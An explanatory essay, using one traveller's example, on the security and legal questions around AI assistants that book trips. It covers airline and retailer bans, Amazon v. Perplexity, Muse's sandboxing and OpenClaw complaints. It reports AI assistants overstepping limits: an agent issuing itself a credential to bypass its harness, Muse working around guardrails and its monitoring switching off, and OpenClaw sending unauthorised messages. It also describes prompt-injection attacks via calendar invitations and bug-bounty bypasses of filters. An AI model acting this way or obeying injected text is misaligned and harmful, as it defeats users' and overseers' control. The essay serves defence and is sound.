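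The rule also applies to travel agencies, which can't use third-party assistants to book United flights for customers and need the airline's permission to use their own AI tools, according to Colhoun, in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*. It also bans browser extensions that act for a customer on United's site. It doesn't affect ordinary browsers, search engine indexing or accessibility tools. Customers may still use AI to research and compare flights, provided the software doesn't access United's site or app.

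United reserves the right to cancel prohibited bookings without notice, but will honour those that assistants made before 11 November. According to news.at, the airline may also penalise prohibited booking practices, up to and including the loss of frequent-flyer miles. If an airline cancelled Maya's flight the day before she left, she could have £310 of hotel nights in Lisbon and no affordable way to get there.

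It is unclear how often this will happen. United hasn't explained how it will detect assistants that book through other companies, and an assistant using Maya's own browser and login could be hard to spot even on United's site. Travel Noire cites a Wall Street Journal report that United has detected relatively few bookings by assistants so far. United hasn't announced an agreement with any outside personal assistant, so travellers can't yet use the exception for written permission.

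United's two main reasons for the ban are account security and regulation. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the airline warns that an assistant with a customer's login could expose personal information, make unintended purchases, change the account or spend miles. At check-in, passengers must also acknowledge that their bags contain no banned items such as explosives, and United says an assistant that does this for them could breach federal rules.

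Shem Malmquist, an aviation safety expert at the Florida Institute of Technology, considers the ban reasonable while the industry deals with the risks (Burg, 2026, *United Airlines Moves To Ban Use Of AI Agents In Booking Flights*). He says an assistant may make decisions or statements that the passenger could later plausibly disown. It would then be unclear what the parties had agreed to and who was responsible. This is a strong objection to impersonation, because the airline's records would show only the passenger. Delegation would weaken the objection, because the records would at least show which steps the assistant took.

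### Other companies' rules

Other US airlines let assistants do more. Since October, Southwest has let customers search and compare its flights inside ChatGPT, but they must complete the purchase themselves on Southwest's own website. Delta permits certain bookings by assistants that authenticate themselves properly, and holds customers responsible for authorising what an assistant does for them. American says some AI tools can already help customers buy tickets, though it monitors automated traffic and blocks it when necessary.

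Delta's policy is the closest of these to delegation. Delta tells customers in advance that they are responsible, which addresses part of Malmquist's worry. The policy would suit Maya's errand best because the assistant could complete the purchase after she approved it, but she would have weaker grounds to complain if the assistant bought the wrong ticket.

The travel companies Expedia and Booking are working with OpenAI, The Indian Express reports, while the bank JPMorgan Chase blocks assistants, according to Engadget. The restaurant-booking service Resy will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. A user whose assistant impersonates her on Resy therefore risks losing her own account as well as the assistant's access.

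Walmart has partnered with Meta's AI assistant, Muse, while Amazon began blocking it on the evening of 20 September, less than two weeks after its launch. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. After the block, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon's site saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use.

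*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them, but this addresses only the complaint about login details. Signing Muse's requests would address the complaint about identification, though it would also let Amazon block Muse more reliably.

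Amazon says that companies offering to buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. It says that food delivery apps and online travel agencies normally need a business to opt in, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Amazon's own tool for buying from other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Amazon is therefore asking Meta to get permission first, but includes brands in its own tool until they object.

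### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

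Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order pending the full case) against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Perplexity probably lacked Amazon's authorisation, whether or not the customers had agreed.

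The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August. Its decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung suggesting at the June hearing that the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. The court came to a different view because the Comet browser runs on the customer's own computer. When the customer asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser carries out those instructions, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

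The court therefore held that the customer accessed Amazon, using the assistant as her tool. Amazon had cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable after its own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. The judges thought Comet was different because everything passed through the customer's computer. They were also reluctant to interpret a criminal law so broadly that ordinary people might commit a crime by using an AI browser. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

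Perplexity's victory was narrow. The judges were assessing how likely Amazon was to win on the evidence so far, and said they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Claims for breach of contract remain possible, and a company that controls its assistant more closely or contacts the website from its own servers might still be liable for hacking.

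Axios notes that Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud. If Meta's computers contact the store directly, the reasoning that helped Perplexity protects Meta much less. An OpenClaw assistant that uses a browser on Maya's own machine is closer to Comet. Where the platform runs could therefore affect its maker's legal position in the United States, although a hotel receiving the booking may notice no difference.

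The ruling also leaves users exposed, because if the customer is the one accessing Amazon, she may also be the one breaking its terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting below McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Suing ordinary shoppers would be expensive and unpopular, so Amazon seems more likely to close their accounts.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected a further attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity off its site, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and Perplexity asked the California court to dismiss it. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had dismissed some of Amazon's claims but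 let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The August decision depended on the route requests took from a customer's computer, so the companies may well argue next over whether requests from a phone take the same route.

### Whether a user may delegate whatever she may do herself

After the August ruling, Perplexity said it would keep fighting for people's right to choose whatever AI they want, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Behind this lies a more general argument that a user may delegate whatever she may do herself. Applied to Maya's flight, it has three premises and a conclusion:

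1. Maya may buy a ticket on the airline's website.
2. If she may do something herself, she may have a person or a tool do it for her.
3. In buying the ticket, the assistant does only what she has authorised.
4. Therefore, the airline should accept the purchase from the assistant as it would from her.

The airline can object to the first premise by arguing that Maya's permission to use its website is conditional, and that it never agreed to let her buy tickets by any method she likes. A defender of the premise can answer that a condition needs a reason, and that airlines have long accepted bookings from secretaries and travel agents. United also allows accessibility tools, which come between the customer and the page as an assistant does. The airline may have the legal right to treat assistants differently, but it owes customers an explanation of how they differ.

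The third premise is often false, because assistants, like secretaries, make mistakes and exceed their instructions. But an airline may know when a travel agent is booking and have an agreement with the agency about errors, whereas it knows nothing about an assistant that logs in as the customer. This is a good reason to demand identification and clear rules on responsibility, but not to refuse an assistant that provides both.

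The baggage declaration tests the second premise. Maya packs her own suitcase, so if the assistant confirms at check-in that it contains nothing dangerous, it is vouching for a bag it has never seen. Even with her permission to answer, the assistant still doesn't know what is in the bag. The question also prompts her to read the list of banned items and remember the spare battery in her coat. If the assistant answers for her, she never sees the list. A human secretary who ticked the box without asking her would create the same problem.

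The second premise is therefore too broad. Some acts count only if the person does them herself, because they report what only she knows or require her attention. The assistant could still help by showing Maya the airline's list, waiting for her answer and passing it on. That would serve the declaration's purpose, though it may not satisfy the regulations. It is safer for the assistant to fill in the rest of the check-in form and leave the declaration to her.

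The exception is narrower than United's ban. Buying a ticket requires Maya's name, dates and money, which she can supply in advance, and nobody asks about her suitcase until check-in. United could let assistants buy tickets and require passengers to make the declaration themselves. Travel Noire points out that United hasn't claimed that federal authorities prohibit all bookings with AI. The case for banning purchases has to rest on security, the disputes Malmquist describes, or commercial interests.

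### Security and commercial motives

"I don't want to create another middleman," United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said at an event in Chicago that week. Search engines, price-comparison sites and online travel agencies already stand between airlines and their passengers. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, told CBS News that United doesn't want to add another, potentially more powerful intermediary, and also wants to avoid the cost of a surge in automated flight searches.

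JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said that airlines worry about AI intermediaries eventually seeking compensation, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026). The worry is not just hypothetical, since Meta reportedly plans to fund Muse from a cut of transactions. Aviation Week observes that airlines could also lose influence over prices and loyalty if assistants control shopping and booking. If Maya asks for the cheapest suitable flight, her assistant has little reason to favour the airline whose loyalty card she carries.

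Perplexity similarly accuses Amazon of objecting to assistants because they don't look at its advertising. Amazon stands to lose sales and advertising revenue if assistants send shoppers to other stores, and it sells its own AI shopping tools. According to Cooley, the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing on the evidence so far.

A company has good security reasons to refuse unidentified assistants, whether or not it also has a commercial motive. Customers take a risk when they give an assistant a password, and a service that can't tell assistants from thieves must either let in some thieves or lock out some customers. It may also have to investigate purchases that customers deny making.

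These security problems mostly come from impersonation, though, and Delta's policy addresses them by requiring assistants to authenticate themselves. United's broader rule covers even supervised assistants, with no automatic exception for one that identifies itself and never handles a password. United can still give written permission case by case, and its first agreements should show which motive matters more. Admitting any assistant that meets published security standards would suggest that the ban was mainly about safety, while Kirby's remark would be the better explanation if United admits only those whose makers agree to favourable commercial terms.

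## Isolation and stored passwords: how a platform limits the assistant

Suppose the Lisbon hotel has an ordinary login page and no arrangement with Maya's platform. The assistant has to sign in with her password, so the platform must store it. If the platform included the password in the text it gives the model, the model could repeat it in an email or type it into a fake login page. An instruction to keep the password secret would make this less likely, but the model can't repeat a password it never receives.

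Later text can override an instruction given to the model, but software outside the model can check each action the model requests. It blocks a connection to a forbidden address whether the request came from a mistake, an attack or a sensible plan. But it can enforce only limits that somebody has defined in terms it can check, such as a maximum payment of £600, so it can't reject a hotel just because Maya would hate it.

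Microsoft rebuilt its Azure SRE Agent, an assistant that looks after cloud systems, because of failures that involved no clever attacks. In an early test, the assistant bypassed its harness by issuing itself a credential. The new design gives it authority for one task at a time, which expires when the task ends, and Microsoft says that prohibited behaviour "fails to execute".

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that safety training can't be enough when the model runs code and sends messages. They want the harness to block dangerous actions before they happen. But the harness also needs protection, because it handles the same emails and web pages as the model, and an attacker who took control of it could switch off its checks. Muse therefore treats the harness as untrusted too.

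Training still helps. Meta says it trained Muse's model to be aware of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in what the assistant reads. *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise covers the model alongside the guardrails, harness and tools around it. But Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta's engineers assumed Muse would make mistakes and sometimes be attacked anyway, so they designed the rest of the system to limit the damage.

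### How Muse keeps the assistant away from passwords

Each Muse user's virtual machine (VM) has its own browser, storage and memory. Many VMs can share a physical server, and software called a hypervisor keeps them apart. If Maya's assistant runs a destructive command, the damage should stay within her VM. But her VM also contains her files and passwords, so she needs protection from her assistant too.

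Meta therefore divides the VM in two. The harness, Maya's working files and the tools that Muse runs for her are in one compartment, and the services that enforce limits run outside it. The compartment has a separate file system, and a program with full administrator rights inside the compartment counts as an unprivileged user outside it. According to Sheasha, the operating system also denies the compartment certain powers, including inspecting arbitrary programs and reconfiguring the network.

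One of the services outside the compartment uses separate models and classifiers to check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats. Classifiers make errors, so this check will sometimes miss an attack, but the compartment's isolation doesn't depend on detecting attacks.

Another service stores Maya's real passwords and access tokens where the model can't read them. The assistant works with placeholders, which the platform replaces with the real credentials only at the network boundary, according to *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, a newsletter article about the launch. Meta says that passwords users type into Muse's browser themselves also go into secure storage. Single-use card numbers offer similar protection for payments.

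Other companies use the technique too. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a program outside the assistant's sandbox that intercepts requests to a named website and adds the secret. If a platform instead replaced placeholders with real passwords in requests to any website, a fake hotel site could collect Maya's password when the assistant sent it her placeholder.

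Everything that leaves the VM must also pass through Sentinel, the outgoing gate. Sentinel looks for a policy that already allows the action and asks the user for approval if it finds none, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Meta says the assistant can't override Sentinel. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios, so Maya could allow a single login at one hotel.

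### One hotel login, layer by layer

Together, these descriptions imply roughly the following route for Maya's login:

1. Maya tells Muse to use her hotel account. The app on her phone sends the message over a secure connection to her VM, where the harness starts a new cycle.
2. The harness assembles the conversation and sends it to the model, which runs outside the VM. The checking service inspects the text on its way to the model and the answer on its way back.
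3. The model requests that the browser submit Maya's email address and a placeholder for her password on the hotel's login page.
4. The browser submits the form, and the request reaches Sentinel. If no policy allows a login at this hotel, Sentinel asks Maya.
5. At the network boundary, the platform replaces the placeholder with the real password and sends the request to the hotel.
6. The hotel accepts the password and returns Maya's account page. The harness gives the page to the model in the next round, and the checking service inspects that text as well.

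The model never receives the password, so an attacker who took over the assistant couldn't copy it and use it later. But the assistant is now logged in and can do whatever Maya's account allows and Sentinel lets through. The hotel's site has usually also returned a session cookie, a string that keeps the browser signed in. If the browser stores the cookie inside the compartment, other programs there might read it and use it as a temporary password.

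Sentinel could also let through an accidental error. Suppose Maya has allowed bookings at this hotel and the model enters the wrong week. The request goes to a permitted site for a permitted purpose, so Sentinel would have to compare the form with her original message to catch the error. Maya has a better chance of noticing it when she approves the payment, if the approval request shows the dates.

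### OpenClaw on Maya's own computer

OpenClaw has counterparts to some of these, but Maya would have to set them up. It can run tools in an optional sandbox, usually a container much like Muse's compartment. Without the sandbox, the assistant's commands run with the rights of the user account that started OpenClaw, which on a home computer probably include access to all of Maya's documents. Even with the sandbox on, the harness normally stays outside it, so a flaw in the harness could expose more than it would in Muse.

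An approval manager can hold a command until the owner allows or refuses it. It is only as strict as the owner's settings, and an owner who tires of the interruptions can let more commands run without approval.

The risk to Maya's hotel login would depend on where she kept her password. If she put it in a configuration file that the assistant's tools could open, the model might receive it while working on something else. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) reconstructs such a case with dummy passwords. A user asks OpenClaw to debug a project, the assistant reads the project's configuration files, and the secrets in them can end up in its reply.

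Maya would also decide whether other computers could reach OpenClaw's control interface, which add-ons to install and when to update. OpenClaw's limits could be tighter than Muse's if its owner were careful, or almost absent if the owner rushed the setup. A careful owner could, for example, run OpenClaw on a spare computer with no saved passwords and give it only one airline account.

### What OpenClaw's users complain about

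Akhond and colleagues studied security problems in OpenClaw by collecting complaints. They gathered more than 25,000 Reddit posts from 13 related forums, written from January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162. They also examined 358 issues labeled as security in OpenClaw's official GitHub repository and kept 180 that described concrete concerns. Two people judged each item independently, and a third settled disagreements.

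The researchers then matched each report to one or more types of weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws. They found 521 instances of 59 types, which they sorted into eight groups.

| Group | Instances | Share | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Open control interfaces; permissions that are too broad |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Leaked chats, keys or files |
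| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Untrusted content that changes what the assistant does |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Unsafe skills, plugins or other added code |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Services that outsiders can reach |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Loops that run up costs |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

One user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another post described an open control interface, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted credentials and poor logging. A GitHub issue about the approval manager reported that users had trouble seeing what they were approving. The developers responded by showing pending actions in the control interface and requiring explicit approval.

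These figures show what people report, not how many installations have each weakness, and the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the reported weaknesses. The models may also have discarded relevant posts. Reviewers found no such errors in the samples they checked, but samples of a few hundred could easily miss an error rate of one in 400, which would mean about 60 lost complaints among the roughly 24,000 posts the models rejected.

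The researchers also extracted 543 security suggestions from the Reddit comments. Limiting access was the most common, at 27%, followed by isolating the assistant, at 17%. Another 10% were about managing credentials. Meta built versions of all three into Muse, but OpenClaw owners have to set them up themselves. People who write security advice on Reddit are probably better able to do that than most owners.

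### Whether outsiders can get in

A "secure" platform can mean one that keeps strangers out, one that controls its own assistant, or one that prevents the company running it from reading users' data. Each requires different protections, and a platform may do the first without the second, or the first two without the third.

| Concern | Main protection in Muse | Main protection in OpenClaw at home |
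|---|---|---|
| Outsiders get in | Separate VMs, which Meta maintains | The owner's network settings, passwords and updates |
| The assistant exceeds its limits | The compartment, placeholders and Sentinel | The sandbox and approvals, if the owner sets them up |
| The company running it looks inside | Meta's policy | No host company, though an outside model provider still receives text |

Meta pays outside researchers up to $300,000 for finding flaws in Muse. When it disclosed its figures on 2 November 2026, it had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings from more than 630 submissions, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. The largest award was for an authentication flaw that, about four months before launch, exposed conversations and access tokens on test machines that Meta employees and engineers were using. Meta shut down the affected service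 and fixed the flaw, but hasn't disclosed how many machines were exposed or whether anyone revoked the tokens.

Shortly before Muse's launch, Meta's engineers found flaws that could have let a user break out of their virtual machine (VM). At least one could have given the user access to sensitive internal Meta databases, according to Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*. Teams began urgent repairs on 27 August, less than two weeks before the release. They fixed the flaws and reduced what Muse's machines could reach on Meta's network.

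An anonymous Meta source told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Koebler notes that such a rush isn't necessarily unusual before a major launch. One insider's account of colleagues' fears is also weak evidence that a breach will happen. The flaws themselves are better evidence of what the isolation between VMs depends on. Several were in the Linux software that runs the machines, and a flaw there can weaken the isolation between all of them.

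After launch, an outside researcher reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's VM, including emails and files, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* adds that the attack worked only if the user clicked "allow" on a prompt with a security notice. Meta lowered the flaw's severity rating and made the warnings more prominent. This fix still relies on the user to refuse, and Meta executives told Axios that people who get too many approval requests may accept them by reflex.

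The remaining findings in this group concern users' own devices. Meta paid $50,000 for a report that a malicious Android app could have obtained credentials from Muse, and $1,000 for a report that someone with access to a Mac could have run code with the Muse app's rights. eWEEK reports that Meta says it fixed both flaws. Meta also fixed a separate Mac flaw that could have let malware already on the computer divert Muse's audio recordings and compromise the user's account.

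None of these reports describes an attacker using a flaw against a Muse customer. The 64 findings don't show that Muse is less secure than a product with fewer, because large rewards attract more people to look for flaws. Comparing the 64 findings with the 521 weaknesses in the complaints study also wouldn't show whether Muse is more secure than OpenClaw, because Meta had judged the findings it paid for to be valid, while the study didn't confirm that the weaknesses it counted were exploitable.

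### Whether the assistant can exceed its limits

Meta paid $90,000 for a finding that a malicious web page could make Muse take actions its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations. eWEEK points out that the disclosure includes no independent check of this result and no figure for how often the classifiers block harmless pages.

Another $90,000 went to a researcher who got past the filter that hides one-time passcodes in email. The bypass could have exposed codes for other accounts, and Meta says it fixed the weakness. The finding also shows that Muse doesn't rely solely on telling the model to ignore such codes, because the platform filters them out, though only the ones it recognises.

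Both attacks got past checks that rely on detecting something in text, either a hostile instruction or a passcode. Testing these checks against known variations helps when the next attack resembles the last one, but keeping Maya's real password out of the compartment helps even if the attack goes undetected.

Muse also caused problems when no one was attacking it. Reuters reported mixed results from Meta employees who tested it as late as launch week, according to *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*. One tester said it handled itineraries and ground transport on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Others found that it worked around guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos, or that its monitoring switched itself off without explanation. Vishal Shah, a vice president at Meta's AI division, told Reuters that errors were inevitable but that the team had built the whole architecture around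 safety, security and privacy.

### Whether Meta can look inside

Meta's policies forbid employees to look inside users' VMs, but David Singleton, a Meta vice president of engineering, told Wired that this was technically possible at launch, SiliconANGLE reports. A policy can deter staff and give Maya grounds for complaint if someone breaks it, but it still depends on people following it, much as an instruction depends on a model following it.

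Muse Confidential VM, a planned version, would replace that policy with encryption, and only the user would hold the key. It would run in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted and inaccessible to the computer's operator. Meta recruited Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike to design the new version, but had apparently not released it by early December.

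In such a system, Maya's phone would normally check what software is running in the protected area before releasing her key. The processor takes a measurement of that software, a kind of digital fingerprint, and signs that measurement. If it matches one the phone is set to accept, the phone can send the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The key or the decrypted data would then have to stay there overnight, because the assistant must be able to read Priya's reply while Maya's phone is off.

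WhatsApp, which Meta owns, already uses this kind of hardware for Private Inference, a feature that lets AI summarise encrypted messages. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the feature before launch and found several vulnerabilities that broke its promise of privacy, all of which Meta has patched, according to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The firm warns that any input the hardware doesn't measure can become a vulnerability, because someone could alter an unmeasured setting that changes what the software does and the proof would still look correct.

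If the processor is sound, the hardware can therefore show that particular software is running and keep the operator out of the software's memory. It can't show that the software is free of flaws. An assistant protected this way could still book the wrong week or follow malicious instructions on a web page, and the hotel would still receive whatever the assistant sent it.

Muse's model runs outside the VM, so encrypting the VM alone would leave Meta able to read the text that the harness sends to the model, which can include Maya's calendar and mail. To keep the promise that not even Meta can read her conversations, the company would have to protect the model's servers as well. It would also be unable to open her VM to investigate problems unless she gave it access.

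Meta has said it will publish the design and submit it to independent audits, though *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* notes that Meta gave no dates for either. Given what the auditors found in WhatsApp's system, Maya would have good reason to wait for the audit report on the new version before using it for anything she wouldn't want Meta to read.

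## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in invitations, email and web pages

A stranger could send Maya a calendar invitation while her assistant, which reads her calendar, is arranging the Lisbon trip. If the description contains an instruction, such as to forward her booking details to an unfamiliar address, the model may follow it as if Maya had typed it. This is prompt injection, and the attacker doesn't need Maya's password because the assistant already has the access the attacker wants. The invitation is untrusted content, meaning text or images that come from someone other than the user.

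### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Carelessly written websites joined their own commands to whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, as he explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

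A language model receives instructions and data in the same input. The harness joins Maya's request, stored facts about her, Priya's email and the hotel's web page into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. The model produces its next output from the whole sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the user's part more weight, but the markers are tokens too, and training makes the model likely, but not certain, to follow them. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, describe attacks that imitate such markers to make a stranger's text look like part of the user's conversation. All four OpenClaw-type assistants that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

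Telling the model to ignore every instruction in outside text wouldn't work for arranging meetings. If Priya asks to meet near the station, Maya wants the assistant to consider that. The model therefore has to judge which of Priya's requests are relevant to arranging the meeting, and an attacker can write a malicious request that seems relevant.

An assistant that schedules appointments and books travel reads a lot of this text. Anyone with Maya's address can email or invite her, and many calendars display an invitation before the recipient has answered it. Strangers also write the hotel descriptions, guest reviews and fare pages that the assistant reads. An attacker would find it much harder to reach an assistant that only edited Maya's own documents.

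### Attacks on Gemini through calendar invitations

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants by planting instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, using only their own accounts. The attacks usually began when the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up. The paper demonstrates 14 scenarios across Gemini's web and phone apps and Google Assistant.

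Some attacks deleted calendar events or sent the user's emails and meeting details to the attacker. Others located the user through the browser or started a video stream over Zoom. In a home with connected appliances, attackers could use an invitation to open the windows or turn on the boiler. These attacks were possible because Gemini had permission to control other apps and devices.

The researchers adapted a car industry standard to rate the risk. They scored each attack's impact by its worst financial, operational, safety or privacy effect, and its likelihood by averaging six factors, including the equipment and expertise needed. They rated most attacks very likely because the attacker needed little more than an ordinary computer and the victim's email address. The paper reports that 73% of the threats rated High to Critical, but its list shows ten of the 14 threats in that range, which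 is 71%.

Deleting events was rated only Medium because a user can usually restore a meeting. That rating may be too low for a trip like Maya's, since deleting the Lisbon meeting could send cancellations to Jonas and Priya after Maya has bought a non-refundable fare.

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. By late June it had added classifiers to detect injected instructions, stricter handling of links, and more confirmations before sensitive actions. Google said it had tested these changes internally and rolled them out to all users before the researchers published.

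Nassi and colleagues estimated that a set of defences they had proposed themselves could reduce the risks to between Very Low and Medium, but they didn't repeat the attacks against Google's changes. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. With the defences in place, the six likelihood scores average 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". If an attacker needed weeks to prepare instead of months, the average would rise to 1.33, and attacks with a critical impact would go from Medium back to High.

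These tests covered Gemini as it was in early 2025, well before Gemini Spark. The researchers also warned of two risks that matter more for newer assistants. An attacker could put instructions in a public restaurant listing and wait for any assistant that searches the area. And if software runs a model whenever a message arrives, an attack might work without the user asking for anything. Maya's assistant runs this way when it watches for changes to her flight overnight.

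### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison argues that an assistant becomes dangerous when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". A stranger's text can then instruct the assistant to collect private data and send it elsewhere. This theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing.

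Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An assistant that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. Willison's version is mainly about stolen data, while Meta's also covers attacks that delete a meeting or book an unwanted room, because it includes the ability to "change state".

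Outside communication is hard to block because even opening a web page can leak private data through the address the assistant requests. Meta therefore suggests that a travel assistant should open only addresses from trusted sources, and never ones the model has composed. Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude, but in July 2026 Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a way around it through links on a page Claude had already opened. The attack revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude's web tool from following such links.

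OpenAI offers a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing requests. Instructions in a web page can still affect ChatGPT's answers in that mode, but attackers have fewer ways to extract stolen data. Willison welcomed the mode because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement, though he inferred that the default settings offer no robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was meant for people at higher risk and reduces what ChatGPT can do.

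### Applying the rule to Maya's trip

If Maya's errand runs in a single session, it has all three properties. The assistant reads Priya's reply and hotel pages, has access to Maya's mailbox and calendar, and sends emails and payments. The platform could instead run each step in a separate session with a fresh context.

| Step | A: untrusted content | B: private data or systems | C: outside action |
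|---|---|---|---|
| Finding free days from busy times | No | Yes | No |
| Writing to Priya | No, if it reads no earlier mail | Yes | Yes |
| Reading Priya's reply | Yes | Yes | No |
| Searching for flights and rooms | Yes | No, if logged out | Yes |
| Paying on the sellers' websites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watching for changes | Yes | Yes | No, apart from alerts to Maya |

Splitting the work between sessions helps only if they don't pass untrusted text to each other. After reading Priya's reply, the assistant could pass on only "Wednesday", "Thursday" or "neither". That would keep out an attacker's instructions, but it would also leave out Priya's request to meet near the station unless the assistant asked Maya about it.

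The Frontier Model Forum describes a "logged out" mode in which an assistant works without the user's credentials. If the assistant searches in this mode, a malicious hotel page can't reach Maya's accounts, but she also won't see prices reserved for members. The search session should return only details such as the flight number, the price and the seller. If it also returned a written summary of the hotels, a hidden instruction might survive in the summary.

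Payment is the only step that splitting the work doesn't protect, because the assistant must read the seller's page, use Maya's details and spend her money in the same step. A connector that returned only prices and booking codes would remove most of the untrusted text, but on an ordinary website Maya has to approve the payment. She loses the fare if the airline's hold expires at three in the morning while she is asleep.

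Meta says the rule doesn't protect against the assistant's own mistakes. It also concedes that the rule is poorly suited to background work, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Maya's overnight watch satisfies the rule only because the assistant is allowed only to alert her. Letting it rebook a cancelled flight would be more useful, but would add the third property while she is asleep.

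### Training and classifiers

Developers can try to make an assistant harder to deceive, instead of limiting what it can do once deceived. They train models on examples of injected instructions and teach them which sources take priority when instructions conflict. This training requires almost nothing of the user and can help against attacks that nobody predicted. It makes failure less likely but can't guarantee that a model will resist any particular email.

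A classifier is a separate program, often another model, that looks for signs of an attack. It can inspect text before the assistant's model acts on it, or an action before the platform carries it out. Anthropic does both in a safeguard called auto mode, so an attack has to get past two checks. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. He calls that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security, since an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

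Classifiers also block legitimate requests. If Priya, an outsider, emails the assistant to ask for a different hotel, a strict classifier might block her message. Making the classifier more lenient might let through an attacker's request for the same change.

### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses ordinary software to prevent untrusted text from adding new actions. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design in detail. Maya's trip would go roughly as follows:

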